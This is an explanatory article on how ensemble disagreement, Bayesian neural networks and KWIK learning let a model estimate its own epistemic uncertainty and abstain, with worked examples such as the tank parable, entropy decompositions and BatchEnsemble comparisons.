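# Ensemble disagreement and Bayesian deep learning as ways for a model to know what it knows

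## What it takes for a learner to know what it knows

Ensemble disagreement and Bayesian deep learning are two families of methods that estimate how far to trust a neural network's prediction on a particular input. An ordinary network gives one prediction per input. These methods collect several predictions from networks that fit the training data about equally well, and treat the spread between the predictions as a sign of ignorance. A deep ensemble is a set of networks with the same design, each trained from a different random starting point. Monte Carlo dropout uses a single network and switches off random units each time it runs. A Bayesian neural network replaces each fixed weight with a probability distribution, and each draw from those distributions gives a slightly different network. The main use of these methods is abstention, where the model declines to answer and defers to a person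 or a fallback. Learning theorists have separately pursued the same goal under the name KWIK, for "knows what it knows". Their algorithms are proven to either answer accurately or output "I don't know", but only for simple kinds of rule.

An old story about tanks shows why we might want a learner to know what it knows. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), retells it from a 1992 work by Dreyfus and Dreyfus. The US Army built a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. It did so well on so little data that the researchers grew suspicious. They found that the photographs of Soviet tanks all came from a sunny day and those of American tanks from a cloudy one, and that the network was sorting the pictures by brightness. Taylor and colleagues call the story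 a parable, and it may not be true. They add a similar one from the machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory trained a classifier to recognise types of bug on microscope slides. The slides for different bugs dated from different days, and the classifier had learned the size of the air bubbles in them.

By the usual standards, the tank network's training went well. The rules "tank type" and "brightness" both fit the photographs perfectly, and a better optimiser would not have helped because the data contain no evidence for one over the other. The designers wanted a system that could detect that the photographs included no Soviet tanks under clouds and ask about that case. Taylor and colleagues call this problem inductive ambiguity identification. The system must detect cases that the training data leave undetermined, but query the user only when necessary, since a system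 that asks about every photograph is safe but useless. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk by Jessica Taylor, gives a milder example. If the training images show only house cats and dogs, a classifier may have no way to infer that wild cats are cats too.

The 2016 agenda listed the tools then available: Bayesian neural networks, dropout, active learning (in which the learner picks which examples to have labelled), conformal prediction (which outputs a set of plausible labels) and KWIK learning. Taylor and colleagues had reservations about most of them. They wrote that a Bayesian classifier would become unsure about a Soviet tank on a cloudy day, provided it had a variable for how much light levels matter to the label. The hard part is getting the right variables into the model and keeping track of the probabilities over them.

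### Randomness and ignorance

The tank network fails because of dataset shift, a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. The shift can be deliberate. Taylor and colleagues imagine the Soviets learning of the system and painting their tanks to look American, much as spammers rewrite messages to get past a filter.

Despite this failure, the tank network could pass a calibration check, which compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. When a calibrated model gives answers with 90% confidence, nine in ten are correct. On new photographs from the same two days, the network would be nearly always right and nearly always sure. Calibration is an average over the test data, so it doesn't show how the network would do on kinds of photograph missing from the test. Adjusting the confidences after training does not fix this either. *Uncertainty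 quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a survey of the field by Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), notes that such adjustments help on data like the training data but work less well as the data shift away from it.

A learner can be unsure because the outcome itself is random (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the learner lacks knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). More data could reduce epistemic uncertainty, but more data of the same kind cannot reduce aleatoric uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin flip and a vocabulary question. Even the best possible model of a fair coin can only give probabilities for heads and tails. A person who speaks no Swahili is just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but a dictionary would give the answer.

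A system that must always answer can ignore whether its uncertainty comes from chance or from lack of knowledge, because even odds lead to the same answer either way. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that the difference matters once the system may refuse, delay, or collect more information. *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) traces the trade-off between errors and abstentions to a 1970 paper by Chow. If a system abstains by asking a person, the kind of uncertainty determines whether asking is worthwhile. A label for one photo of a Soviet tank on a cloudy day rules out the brightness rule for good, whereas tossing a coin already known to be fair doesn't help predict the next toss.

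The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example of two classes that overlap when the learner is given one measurement but separate cleanly when it is given two. The second measurement removes uncertainty that seemed irreducible with only the first. For this reason, Gillis and Trappenberg describe the distinction as a modelling convention rather than a property of the data.

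Hüllermeier and Waegeman divide epistemic uncertainty into two parts. A learner works with a set of candidate rules and may be unsure which one is best, which they call approximation uncertainty. It may also be unsure whether any of the candidates is good, which they call model uncertainty. Comparing the candidates with one another can reveal approximation uncertainty, but it is a poor way to detect model uncertainty because the comparison leaves out any rule outside the set.

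### Splitting total uncertainty in two

Entropy turns these ideas into numbers. For a yes-or-no question on which a model gives probability p to "yes", the entropy is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

It is 0 bits when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum, 1 bit, at p = 0.5. Now take M models and one input. Let pₘ be the probability from model m and let p̄ be the average of all M probabilities. Then

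h(p̄) = (1/M) Σ h(pₘ) + D.

The left side, the entropy of the averaged prediction, is the total uncertainty. On the right side, the average entropy of the individual predictions serves as the measure of aleatoric uncertainty, and the remainder D, the disagreement score, as the measure of epistemic uncertainty. D is never negative, because the averaged prediction cannot be more certain than the individual predictions are on average, and it is zero only when all M models give the same probability. The same identity holds for more than two classes with the general form of entropy.

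*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) explains the reasoning behind the labels. If a network's weights are fixed, any uncertainty left in its prediction must come from noise in the outcome. Averaging that uncertainty over all plausible weights and subtracting the result from the total leaves the uncertainty that comes from not knowing the weights. This remainder is called the mutual information between the outcome and the weights.

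Suppose that four models look at one input. The table works out three cases.

| Probability of "yes" from the four models | Average | Total uncertainty | Average single entropy | Disagreement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.88 bits | 0.12 bits |

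The rows have the same averaged prediction, 0.5, so a learner that abstains based on total uncertainty would treat them alike. When all four models give 0.5, they agree that the input is a coin flip, and there is no disagreement to resolve by asking. When two give 0.99 and two give 0.01, each model is nearly certain and half of them must be badly wrong. This happens in the tank example, where two models learned tank type and two learned brightness.

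The score of 0.92 bits measures how much a label would reduce, on average, the doubt about which models are right. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) wanted to choose the examples most worth labelling. For each example, they asked how much the label would reduce, on average, the entropy of the posterior, which is the probability distribution over a model's parameters after the training data have been taken into account. In the 0.99 and 0.01 case, the two camps start out equally likely to be right, which is 1 bit of doubt. If the label is "yes", the camp that gave 0.99 becomes 99 times as likely as the other, and the doubt drops to 0.08 bits. The label has removed 0.92 bits, which equals the disagreement score, whereas it would remove nothing if all four models gave 0.5.

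Computing this directly is usually impractical, because the model has many parameters and each possible label of each candidate example requires a new posterior. Houlsby and colleagues avoided this problem by noting that mutual information is symmetric, so it can be computed from the entropies of the predictions instead. This requires only one posterior, and for a yes-or-no question each prediction is a single number. They named the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement.

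Depeweg and colleagues tested whether the split correctly identifies where a model lacks data. They generated 750 points from a wavy curve whose noise level changed along its length, with many points at the centre and edges and few in between. The disagreement score was high where points were scarce, but total uncertainty did not pick out those regions. When they used each score to choose new points to label, the disagreement score led to better models on this problem and on a simulated control task with complicated noise. The results were about equally good on a third problem, where both scores rose in the same places. These were toy problems with small networks, so they show that the split can work but provide little evidence of how well it works on photographs.

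The score can be low even when the models disagree, as the table's last row shows. Two models favour "yes" and two favour "no", but the score is only 0.12 because each model also gives the other answer a substantial probability. Gillis and Trappenberg describe the same weakness for larger numbers of classes, where models with spread-out but different predictions can produce a low score. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) questions whether any additive split of this kind is meaningful.

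### The KWIK contract

The formula doesn't determine how high a score is too high, or how many errors will score below a given threshold. In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) instead started by defining the guarantee they wanted from a learner, then looked for algorithms that could meet it.

The setting is a game between a learner and an environment. Both know a set H of candidate rules, or hypotheses, and two tolerances, ε and δ. The environment secretly picks one of the candidates, h\*, as the true rule. In each round it presents an input x, and it may choose the most awkward one available. The learner outputs either a prediction or the symbol ⊥, for "I don't know". After a ⊥ the learner gets to observe the true output, perhaps with noise. After a prediction it observes nothing. The learner must satisfy two conditions:

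- Every prediction lies within ε of the true value h\*(x). One larger error and the whole run counts as a failure, and the probability of a failed run is at most δ.
- The number of ⊥ over the whole run stays below a fixed bound B(ε, δ), ideally one that grows no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size parameters of H.

The assumption that the true rule is among the candidates has the name realizability.

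Older theories of learning give weaker guarantees than KWIK or assume easier conditions. In the "probably approximately correct" model, the learner first receives a batch of labelled examples, and later inputs come from the same fixed distribution. In the mistake-bound model, the inputs are adversarial, as in KWIK, but the learner must always answer, and the guarantee limits only its total number of mistakes. Any KWIK learner becomes a mistake-bound learner with the same bound if it guesses wherever it would have output ⊥. Converting in the other direction can make the bound exponentially larger. Montasser notes that for some very simple rules, such as intervals on a line, learning with abstention is impossible when an adversary picks every input.

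KWIK is attractive for the tank problem because its guarantee allows adversarial inputs. A guarantee that assumes a fixed distribution no longer holds when the distribution changes. KWIK assumes no distribution, so its guarantee holds even if an enemy chooses which tanks to show and when, as long as the true rule for labelling them stays the same. Li and colleagues were instead thinking of reinforcement learning, where a program learns by acting and its actions determine what it sees next.

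In the opening example of the KWIK paper, an agent crosses a small network of roads. Each road has a known list of three features, and its cost is a weighted sum of those features with unknown weights. The agent first takes the middle of three routes and learns that a road with features [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and one with [1, 0, 0] costs 1. A standard regression might choose weights of 1, 1 and 1, which fit these data. With those weights, the predicted cost is 14 for the top route and 13 for the middle one, so the agent stays on the middle route forever, even though the top route actually costs 12. A KWIK learner predicts a cost only when the data determine it. A road with features [0, 1, 1] must cost 3 − 1 = 2, whatever the weights, because its features are the difference of two lists already seen. No combination of those lists gives [0, 0, 1], so for that road the learner outputs ⊥, meaning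 "I don't know". Observing that road's cost once determines all three weights. With d features and no noise, such a learner outputs ⊥ at most d times.

### Enumeration and its proof

When H is finite and the labels carry no noise, one algorithm works for every H. It keeps a list of the hypotheses that the data have not yet ruled out, called the version space. The list starts as all of H. For each input x, the algorithm computes the output of every hypothesis on the list. If they all give the same output, it returns that output. If any two differ, it returns ⊥, observes the true label y, and deletes every hypothesis whose output was not y.

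The true rule h\* always matches the label, so the algorithm never deletes it. Whenever all the remaining hypotheses agree on x, h\* is among them, so their shared prediction is correct, with zero error and no chance of failure. The algorithm returns ⊥ only when two remaining hypotheses differ on x. At most one of those two can match the label y, so the algorithm then deletes at least one hypothesis. It starts with |H| hypotheses and never deletes h\*, so it can make at most |H| − 1 deletions and therefore returns ⊥ at most |H| − 1 times.

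In the tank example, if "tank type" and "brightness" are the only two hypotheses, the learner returns ⊥ ("I don't know") at most once. It answers on sunny Soviet tanks and cloudy American ones, where both rules agree, and returns ⊥ on the first photograph where they disagree. A person's label for that photograph then rules out one of them permanently.

Li and colleagues give the example of a bar with n patrons, one of whom is an instigator, whose presence starts a fight, and another a peacemaker, whose presence prevents it. The owner sees who is in tonight and wants to predict whether there will be a fight. With 10 patrons there are 10 × 9 = 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so enumeration returns ⊥ at most 89 times. (Li and colleagues state the bound a little loosely, as n(n − 1), or 90.) A learner that memorises the outcome for every group may return ⊥ once for each of the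 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible groups.

Suppose five of the ten patrons turn up on the first night. A pair predicts a fight if its instigator is among the five present and its peacemaker is among the five absent, which is true of 5 × 5 = 25 pairs. The other 65 predict calm, so the learner returns ⊥. A fight then eliminates 65 pairs, and a calm evening eliminates 25. In this example, the outcome after the first ⊥ always eliminates at least nine pairs, so the actual worst-case number of ⊥s is below 89. The learner can also answer some questions before it has seen any outcomes. If all ten patrons are in the bar, the peacemaker must be there, so all 90 pairs predict calm.

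A KWIK learner can be certain and wrong when realizability fails, meaning that the true rule lies outside H. Suppose the bar has two instigators, Ann and Bob, and no peacemaker. Ann comes in alone on the first night and there is a fight. The learner deletes every pair that does not name Ann as the instigator, which leaves nine. The next night Bob comes in alone. All nine remaining pairs predict no fight, so the learner answers "no fight" and is wrong, because it has assumed that there is only one instigator. It observes no label when it answers, so it will repeat the mistake every time Bob comes in alone. Nor can it keep answering ⊥ forever, since Li and colleagues ask that the bound on ⊥ hold even when the true rule lies outside H, although accuracy need not. In her talk for MIRI, Taylor counted realizability among the main problems with KWIK, because a learner's hypotheses have to fit inside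 the learner and so will not include the actual universe.

### When the labels are noisy

Noise changes what counts as a correct answer. The simplest noisy problem is a biased coin with an unknown probability p of heads. The learner has to predict p itself, to within ε, and each ⊥ buys it one flip. It returns ⊥ until it has T flips and from then on outputs the fraction of heads. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, the chance that this fraction misses p by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2Tε²). Setting that equal to δ and solving for T gives the KWIK bound

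B(ε, δ) = (1 / 2ε²) ln(2/δ).

An answer within 0.1 of the truth, with a 5% chance of failure, takes 185 flips. Cutting the chance of failure to one in a thousand raises the number to 381. An answer within 0.01 of the truth takes far more flips, 18,445 for the same 5% chance of failure.

A learner that has seen 185 flips of a fair coin will output something near 0.5 and stop returning ⊥. It still cannot predict the next flip, but KWIK does not require that, because it reserves ⊥ for epistemic uncertainty and counts a good estimate of the odds as knowledge. Similarly, in the first row of the table above, four models at 0.5 have a disagreement score of zero.

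A learner needs many more observations when an observation of one input gives no information about the next. For ten unrelated coins, Li and colleagues run ten copies of the coin learner and divide the permitted failure probability among them. At a tolerance of 0.1 and a total failure probability of 5%, each coin needs 300 flips, or 3,000 altogether.

Noise also prevents the learner from deleting a hypothesis after one observation, since tails can come up even when the true rule gives heads a 90% chance. In Li and colleagues' method, when two candidate predictors give probabilities that are too far apart, the learner returns ⊥ and adds each predictor's squared error on the observed outcome to that predictor's running total. After enough such rounds, the predictor with the larger total is, with high probability, the wrong one, and the learner drops it. The number of rounds needed again grows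 with 1/ε² and only logarithmically with 1/δ.

This noisy version is close to what people do with neural networks. Taylor's talk illustrated KWIK with eight labelled points on a plane and four different classifiers that fit all of them. The classifiers disagreed about a new point, so the system asked a human. The same drawing could depict an ensemble of four networks. Each network fits the training data, so the data have not ruled it out, and disagreement between networks is a reason to abstain. For noise-free rules, checking whether any two surviving rules differ on a point is equivalent to checking whether the disagreement score is above zero, because each rule gives probability 0 or 1 and therefore has zero entropy.

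Ensemble disagreement and enumeration differ once a threshold is applied. If one of 90 such rules disagrees with the rest, the score is only 0.09 bits, which might well fall below a practical threshold, whereas enumeration stops at any disagreement. A more serious difference is that enumeration checks every surviving hypothesis, while an ensemble checks only the few networks that training happened to produce. If all of them learned brightness, they will agree about a Soviet tank under clouds, and the system will answer. How closely an ensemble resembles enumeration therefore depends on which networks it contains and how differently they generalise.

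## Deep ensembles and the disagreement between their members

The easiest way to get several networks that fit the same data is to train one design several times and change only the random numbers. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, offered this as a substitute for Bayesian neural networks, which they considered harder to implement and slower to train. The procedure has four steps:

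1. Choose one architecture that outputs a probability for each class, and a loss function that is a proper scoring rule (explained below).
2. Make M copies, the members, and give each its own random starting weights. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend M = 5.
3. Train every member separately on the whole training set, with the examples in a different random order for each.
4. Run all M members on a new input and average their probabilities.

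Members of a deep ensemble differ only in their random seeds, the numbers that start the computer's random number generator. The seed determines a member's starting weights and the order in which it sees the training examples.

A scoring rule grades a forecast once the outcome is known. It is proper if predicting the true probabilities is the only way to get the best average grade. Suppose 70% of the photographs that look a certain way show Soviet tanks. Under the logarithmic loss that most classifiers use, a network that predicts 70% has an average loss of 0.61, and one that predicts 99% has an average loss of 1.39. Absolute error is not proper, because the network would minimize it by predicting 100%. Using a proper rule matters when splitting total uncertainty, because each member's own entropy serves as the measure of aleatoric uncertainty. If training rewarded exaggerated probabilities,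 that entropy would understate how random the outcome is.

For numerical predictions, each member outputs a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ². The ensemble predicts the average of the means, μ\*, with variance

(1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ\*)².

The average of the members' own variances is the aleatoric part. The spread of their means is the disagreement.

Five members need five training runs, five sets of stored weights and five computations for every prediction. They can train at the same time because they do not interact. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that stand in for engineering simulations, points out that this shortens the wait but saves no computation or storage. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured an error rate of 22.2% for one network, 19.1% for five and 18.7% for ten, so most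 of the improvement came with the first five. These gains come from averaging the members' predictions, and do not show that disagreement adds anything to a single network's confidence.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also trained ensembles on handwritten digits and tested them on letters. The entropy of the averaged prediction on letters rose with the number of members, which is what a system needs if it is to abstain on unfamiliar inputs. But the members agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1, so their disagreement gave little warning for that letter.

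### Why a different seed gives a different function

Training moves a network's weights downhill on a loss surface, where each point is one setting of all the weights and the height is the training loss. In linear regression, the surface is a single bowl (provided the data determine the weights uniquely), and every starting point leads to the same bottom. A neural network's surface has many low regions. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) asked whether networks in different regions make different predictions. They wanted to explain why ensembles had beaten approximate Bayesian networks under dataset shift in a 2019 benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues.

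Fort and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and counted how often two networks gave an image different labels. Snapshots from a single training run mostly agreed. Networks trained from different starting weights disagreed much more, and their weight vectors were almost at right angles. The researchers then varied the weights around one finished network in several ways, including dropout. The altered networks could lie far from the original in weight space, but their predictions stayed close to the original's.

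The difference was large on unfamiliar inputs. Fort and colleagues showed the CIFAR-10 networks photographs of house numbers from a dataset called SVHN and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence among five networks, which is the disagreement score up to a constant factor. It was 0.384 for independent runs and 0.153 for snapshots from one run. For two methods that sample weights from a bell curve around one solution, it was 0.087 and 0.034. Both the starting weights and the order of the examples made independent runs more diverse, but the starting weights mattered more.

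A straight line between two trained networks crosses a region of high loss, but curved paths of low loss also connect them. Along such a path, the accuracy hardly changes while the predictions change a great deal. Two networks can therefore be equally good on the training data, and even be joined by a chain of equally good networks, and still generalise differently.

None of this guarantees that the members will differ on the input that matters, because they share an architecture and a training set that push them towards the same rules. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that graph neural networks, which process data in the form of linked nodes, converged to nearly the same function across runs with different seeds. Their predictions still agreed under dataset shift, even as their errors grew. The paper calls this "epistemic collapse".

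### The Bayesian reading

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues described their method as non-Bayesian. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argue that it is a good approximation to what a Bayesian would compute. Given training data D, a Bayesian predicts the outcome y for an input x by averaging over every setting of the weights w:

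p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw.

The factor p(w | D) is the posterior. Ordinary training replaces this average with a single setting of the weights. That would do little harm if only one setting fit the training data well, but a large network usually has many that do.

A computer can use only a few settings to estimate the integral, so the choice of settings matters. Wilson and Izmailov point out that two settings that produce almost the same function are largely redundant, even if both are probable. Many Bayesian approximations take all their samples from one low-loss region, where the functions barely differ. A deep ensemble takes one sample from each of several regions, so each sample changes the average more.

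Wilson and Izmailov tested the idea on a one-dimensional problem small enough that they could get a near-exact answer by combining 200 runs of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method. An ensemble of 50 networks came close to that answer, including the wide uncertainty in the gaps between clusters of data. Variational inference, which fits a simple distribution around one solution, was far too confident in the gaps, and drawing more samples from it did not help. They also combined the two approaches in MultiSWAG, which draws several samples around each ensemble member. MultiSWAG takes the same time to train as an ensemble and needs more computation per prediction, but it did better than the ensemble on heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

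Lakshminarayanan and colleagues distinguished ensembles from Bayesian averaging, arguing that Bayesian averaging assumes one hypothesis is right and averages only until the data show which. Combining models can produce a richer rule than any one of them, which helps when no single hypothesis is right. Wilson and Izmailov accept this for some ensembles but reply that deep ensembles retrain a single architecture, so their members should converge on one function as data accumulate, just as the posterior does.

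*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) rejects the Bayesian reading of ensemble disagreement. If the training objective determines the prediction, every seed gives the same answer and disagreement falls below the true epistemic uncertainty. If it doesn't, the disagreement is noise from the starting weights, and its size depends on an optimisation setting. The paper makes an exception for ensembles whose starting weights come from the prior (the distribution over weights before any data) and whose training stays anchored to those weights. Gillis and Trappenberg describe a method of this kind by Pearce and colleagues, which penalises each member for moving away from its own random draw from the prior.

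The objection is more serious for abstention than for accuracy. Wilson and Izmailov argue mainly about the averaged prediction, and they say outright that a good average does not require faithful samples from the posterior. A rule that abstains when members disagree also needs the right amount of spread between their predictions, and the evidence Wilson and Izmailov give that ensembles provide it comes from one small problem.

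### What the bootstrap adds

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, approach the same question using the bootstrap instead of starting from a posterior. The bootstrap is a standard statistical method for showing how much an estimate would change if the data had come out differently. It randomly perturbs the dataset many times, refits the model each time and measures the spread of the results.

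They first work out how the mutual information, the quantity that the disagreement score estimates, behaves when the number of training examples n is large:

mutual information ≈ (1/2n) Σₖ σₖ² / pₖ.

Here pₖ is the true probability of class k for this input, and σₖ²/n is the variance of the model's estimate of that probability. Doubling the data halves the epistemic uncertainty. For a yes-or-no question with true probability p, the formula becomes the variance of the estimate divided by 2p(1 − p). If the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.05, the epistemic uncertainty is 0.005 when p is 0.5 and 0.026 when p is 0.95. The same variation in the estimate therefore produces about five times as much epistemic uncertainty when the outcome is nearly certain.

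Jain and Bates's bootstrap estimator gives every training example a random positive weight, trains a model on the weighted data and repeats this B times. It then computes the disagreement score of the B models as if they were an ensemble. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the ratio of the true mutual information to this estimate tends to 1 as n grows. In a small logistic regression, 100 bootstrap fits looked much like 100 draws from the true posterior, and the two uncertainty estimates agreed closely.

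With neural networks, each bootstrap model depends on both the reweighted dataset and the seed. Let p̄(d) be the average prediction over all seeds for one reweighted dataset d, let p̄ be the average over all datasets and seeds, and let H be the entropy. The bootstrap estimate is then the sum of two parts:

- **Data-sampling part:** H(p̄) minus the average of H(p̄(d)) over datasets. It measures how much predictions would change with a different sample of data.
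- **Seed part:** the average of H(p̄(d)) minus the average entropy of the single networks. It measures how much predictions change when only the seed does.

A deep ensemble computes the same quantity as the seed part, but on the original dataset, and leaves out the data-sampling part.

To compare the parts, Jain and Bates trained an ensemble of B networks on the full data and B more on each of B reweighted datasets. With B = 25, they trained 650 networks per task, but for ImageNet they used B = 10. They plotted the quantities for every test input and fitted straight lines through the origin. The slopes in the table give the typical size of each quantity as a multiple of the seed part. The last column shows how similarly the deep ensemble and the seed part rank the test inputs.

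| Dataset | Training examples | Data-sampling part ÷ seed part | Deep ensemble ÷ seed part | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 50,000 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 1.28 million | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | 900 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| AG News (news articles) | 120,000 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

The seed part was larger than the data-sampling part on every dataset, and the deep ensemble tracked it well. Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles work because they capture most of the epistemic uncertainty. Judging roughly by the ratio of the slopes, the ensemble captures almost nine-tenths of the bootstrap total on CIFAR-10 (0.98 out of 1.11) but only about half on ISIC (0.84 out of 1.66). ISIC is the medical task, with 900 training images, and the one where deferring uncertain cases to a doctor would be most useful.

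Dataset size is probably not the whole explanation. ImageNet has far more images than CIFAR-10 but a higher slope. When Jain and Bates cut CIFAR-10 to 5% of its images, the slope rose only from 0.11 to 0.21. On ISIC they trained a small network on features from a fixed, pretrained network, and on AG News they fine-tuned a pretrained language model. In both cases the seed set the starting values of only a small part of the system, which may be why the seed part was relatively smaller.

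A bigger ensemble makes the averaged prediction steadier, but it does not make the members agree or add information about an input that the training data left undetermined. These limits qualify Jain and Bates's suggestion that a bigger ensemble may reduce prediction uncertainty more than extra data would.

### The assumptions behind the proof

The proof that the bootstrap estimate is right for large n needs twelve assumptions, which come down to these:

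- The model is correctly specified, meaning that some setting of the weights gives exactly the true probabilities, and the training examples are independent draws from one distribution.
- The data can identify that setting, so no other setting fits equally well in the long run.
- Predictions change smoothly with the weights, and the Fisher information (a measure of how sharply the data pin the weights down) is not singular.
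- The prior gives positive density to the true setting and its neighbourhood.
- Training gets very close to the best fit on each dataset.
- The family of possible models is not too complex, and some technical bounds hold on how widely the predictions vary.

Correct specification is the most important of these and has the same role as realizability for a KWIK learner. Jain and Bates concede that correct specification and identifiability are doubtful for deep networks. Identifiability fails because swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the function.

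The theorem also relies on conditions that the experiments don't seem to meet. In Jain and Bates's logistic regression, each dataset has one best fit, which training finds from any starting point. The seed part is therefore zero, and an ensemble that varied only the seed would show no epistemic uncertainty, while the posterior and the bootstrap both show some. The theorem's assumptions make every case resemble this one as the data grow, because they require training to land ever closer to a single best fit. Its result about the sum of the two parts therefore holds in conditions where almost all of the sum comes from data sampling. In the experiments most of it came from seeds, which suggests that real networks are far from those conditions. The experiments show that ensembles capture most of what the bootstrap measures, but not that this is the Bayesian quantity.

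Both parts also miss bias, the errors that every refit shares. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that this bias makes epistemic uncertainty look too small and aleatoric uncertainty too large. They add that different methods capture different sources of variation, so the resulting estimates are incomplete and hard to interpret.

### Making the members differ more

Training each member on its own bootstrap sample is an obvious way to add the data-sampling part that a deep ensemble leaves out, but Lakshminarayanan and colleagues got worse results when they tried it. A standard bootstrap sample draws n examples with replacement, so it contains only about 63% of the distinct originals, and deep networks do worse with less data. Jain and Bates's random weights keep every example in the training set, but the reweighted networks still averaged 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared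 with 83% for ordinary members.

In medical imaging, people sometimes reuse the models from cross-validation, each trained without a different part of the data, as an ensemble. *Lost in the Folds* (2026) warns that these models may disagree about an image because some were trained without the relevant examples, even when the full dataset would be enough to determine the answer. A system that abstains when the models disagree would then abstain on cases it could have learned to answer.

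Randomized prior functions make ensemble members disagree away from the training data without removing any of that data. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) studies agents that explore for rewards. If an agent has only ever received a reward of zero, every member of its ensemble may learn to predict zero everywhere. The members then agree about places the agent has never visited, so the agent has no reason to go there.

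Osband and colleagues' remedy is to give each member a second network, with random weights that training never changes. The member's prediction is the sum of the two networks' outputs, and training adjusts the trainable network until the sum fits the data. If the fixed network outputs 2 at a visited place where the reward is 0, the trainable network learns to output −2 there. At an unvisited place nothing forces the two outputs to cancel, so members with different fixed networks tend to keep different predictions. For linear models with Gaussian noise, they prove that a version of this procedure, which also adds noise to the labels, produces exact samples from the posterior. There is no such proof for deep networks, and the amount of disagreement depends on how large the designer makes the fixed networks' outputs.

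Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, found that prior functions can significantly improve an ensemble's joint predictions, meaning its predictions for several inputs taken together. Bootstrapping helped further when outcomes were noisier for some inputs than for others, so the poor results that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues got with bootstrapping may not hold for every task.

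A designer could also mix architectures. Changing only the seed produces the rules that one architecture tends to learn, whereas a different architecture may learn others, adding candidates the ensemble would otherwise lack. The disagreement is then harder to interpret, since a weak member may differ from the rest only because it is worse. Wilson and Izmailov's argument would also no longer apply directly, because it relies on retraining a single architecture.

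### Cheaper ensembles

Other researchers have tried to keep the disagreement while using less computation and memory. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) lists batch, masked and packed ensembles among such methods. Batch ensembles come from *BatchEnsemble* (2020), in which all members share one weight matrix W in each layer. Member k has only two short vectors of its own, rₖ and sₖ, and multiplies the weight in row i and column j of W by the i-th entry of rₖ and the j-th entry of sₖ. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. Ten separate members would need ten million, while ten BatchEnsemble members need 1.02 million.

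Two studies from January 2026 disagree about whether such similar members can replace a real ensemble. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and found almost no disagreement between BatchEnsemble's members. Their disagreement was 0.002 on ordinary test images, compared with 0.037 for a deep ensemble, 0.008 compared with 0.176 on heavily corrupted images, and 0.010 compared with 0.277 on images of house numbers. BatchEnsemble's accuracy and calibration were close to those of a single network. On the corrupted images, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.32 for a single network, 0.31 for BatchEnsemble and 0.21 for a deep ensemble.

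Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, got much better results on five tabular datasets and two time series, using small networks and ten members. BatchEnsemble roughly matched deep ensembles in accuracy and the quality of its probabilities, and generally beat Monte Carlo dropout. It also ranked inputs by difficulty about as well as a deep ensemble, except on California house prices, where the deep ensemble did better when only the most certain 30–65% of predictions were counted.

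To create a dataset shift, Blørstad and colleagues moved rows with extreme values of two influential features from the training data to the test set. On the California data, the typical error of both kinds of ensemble rose from about 0.10 to 0.18, while the errors of a single network and Monte Carlo dropout rose to about 0.54. The part of the predicted variance due to disagreement between members rose from 0.001 in both ensembles to 0.073 in BatchEnsemble and 0.386 in the deep ensemble.

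The larger rise is not necessarily better, because a well-calibrated variance should match the squared error on average. A typical error of 0.18 corresponds to a squared error of about 0.03, but the total predicted variance was 0.11 for BatchEnsemble and 0.42 for the deep ensemble. Both variances were too high, especially the deep ensemble's, although a few extreme rows may dominate these averages. Either ensemble would have signalled the shift, but an abstention threshold chosen for one would not suit the other. On a diabetes dataset, the same kind of shift barely changed the disagreement or the errors of any method.

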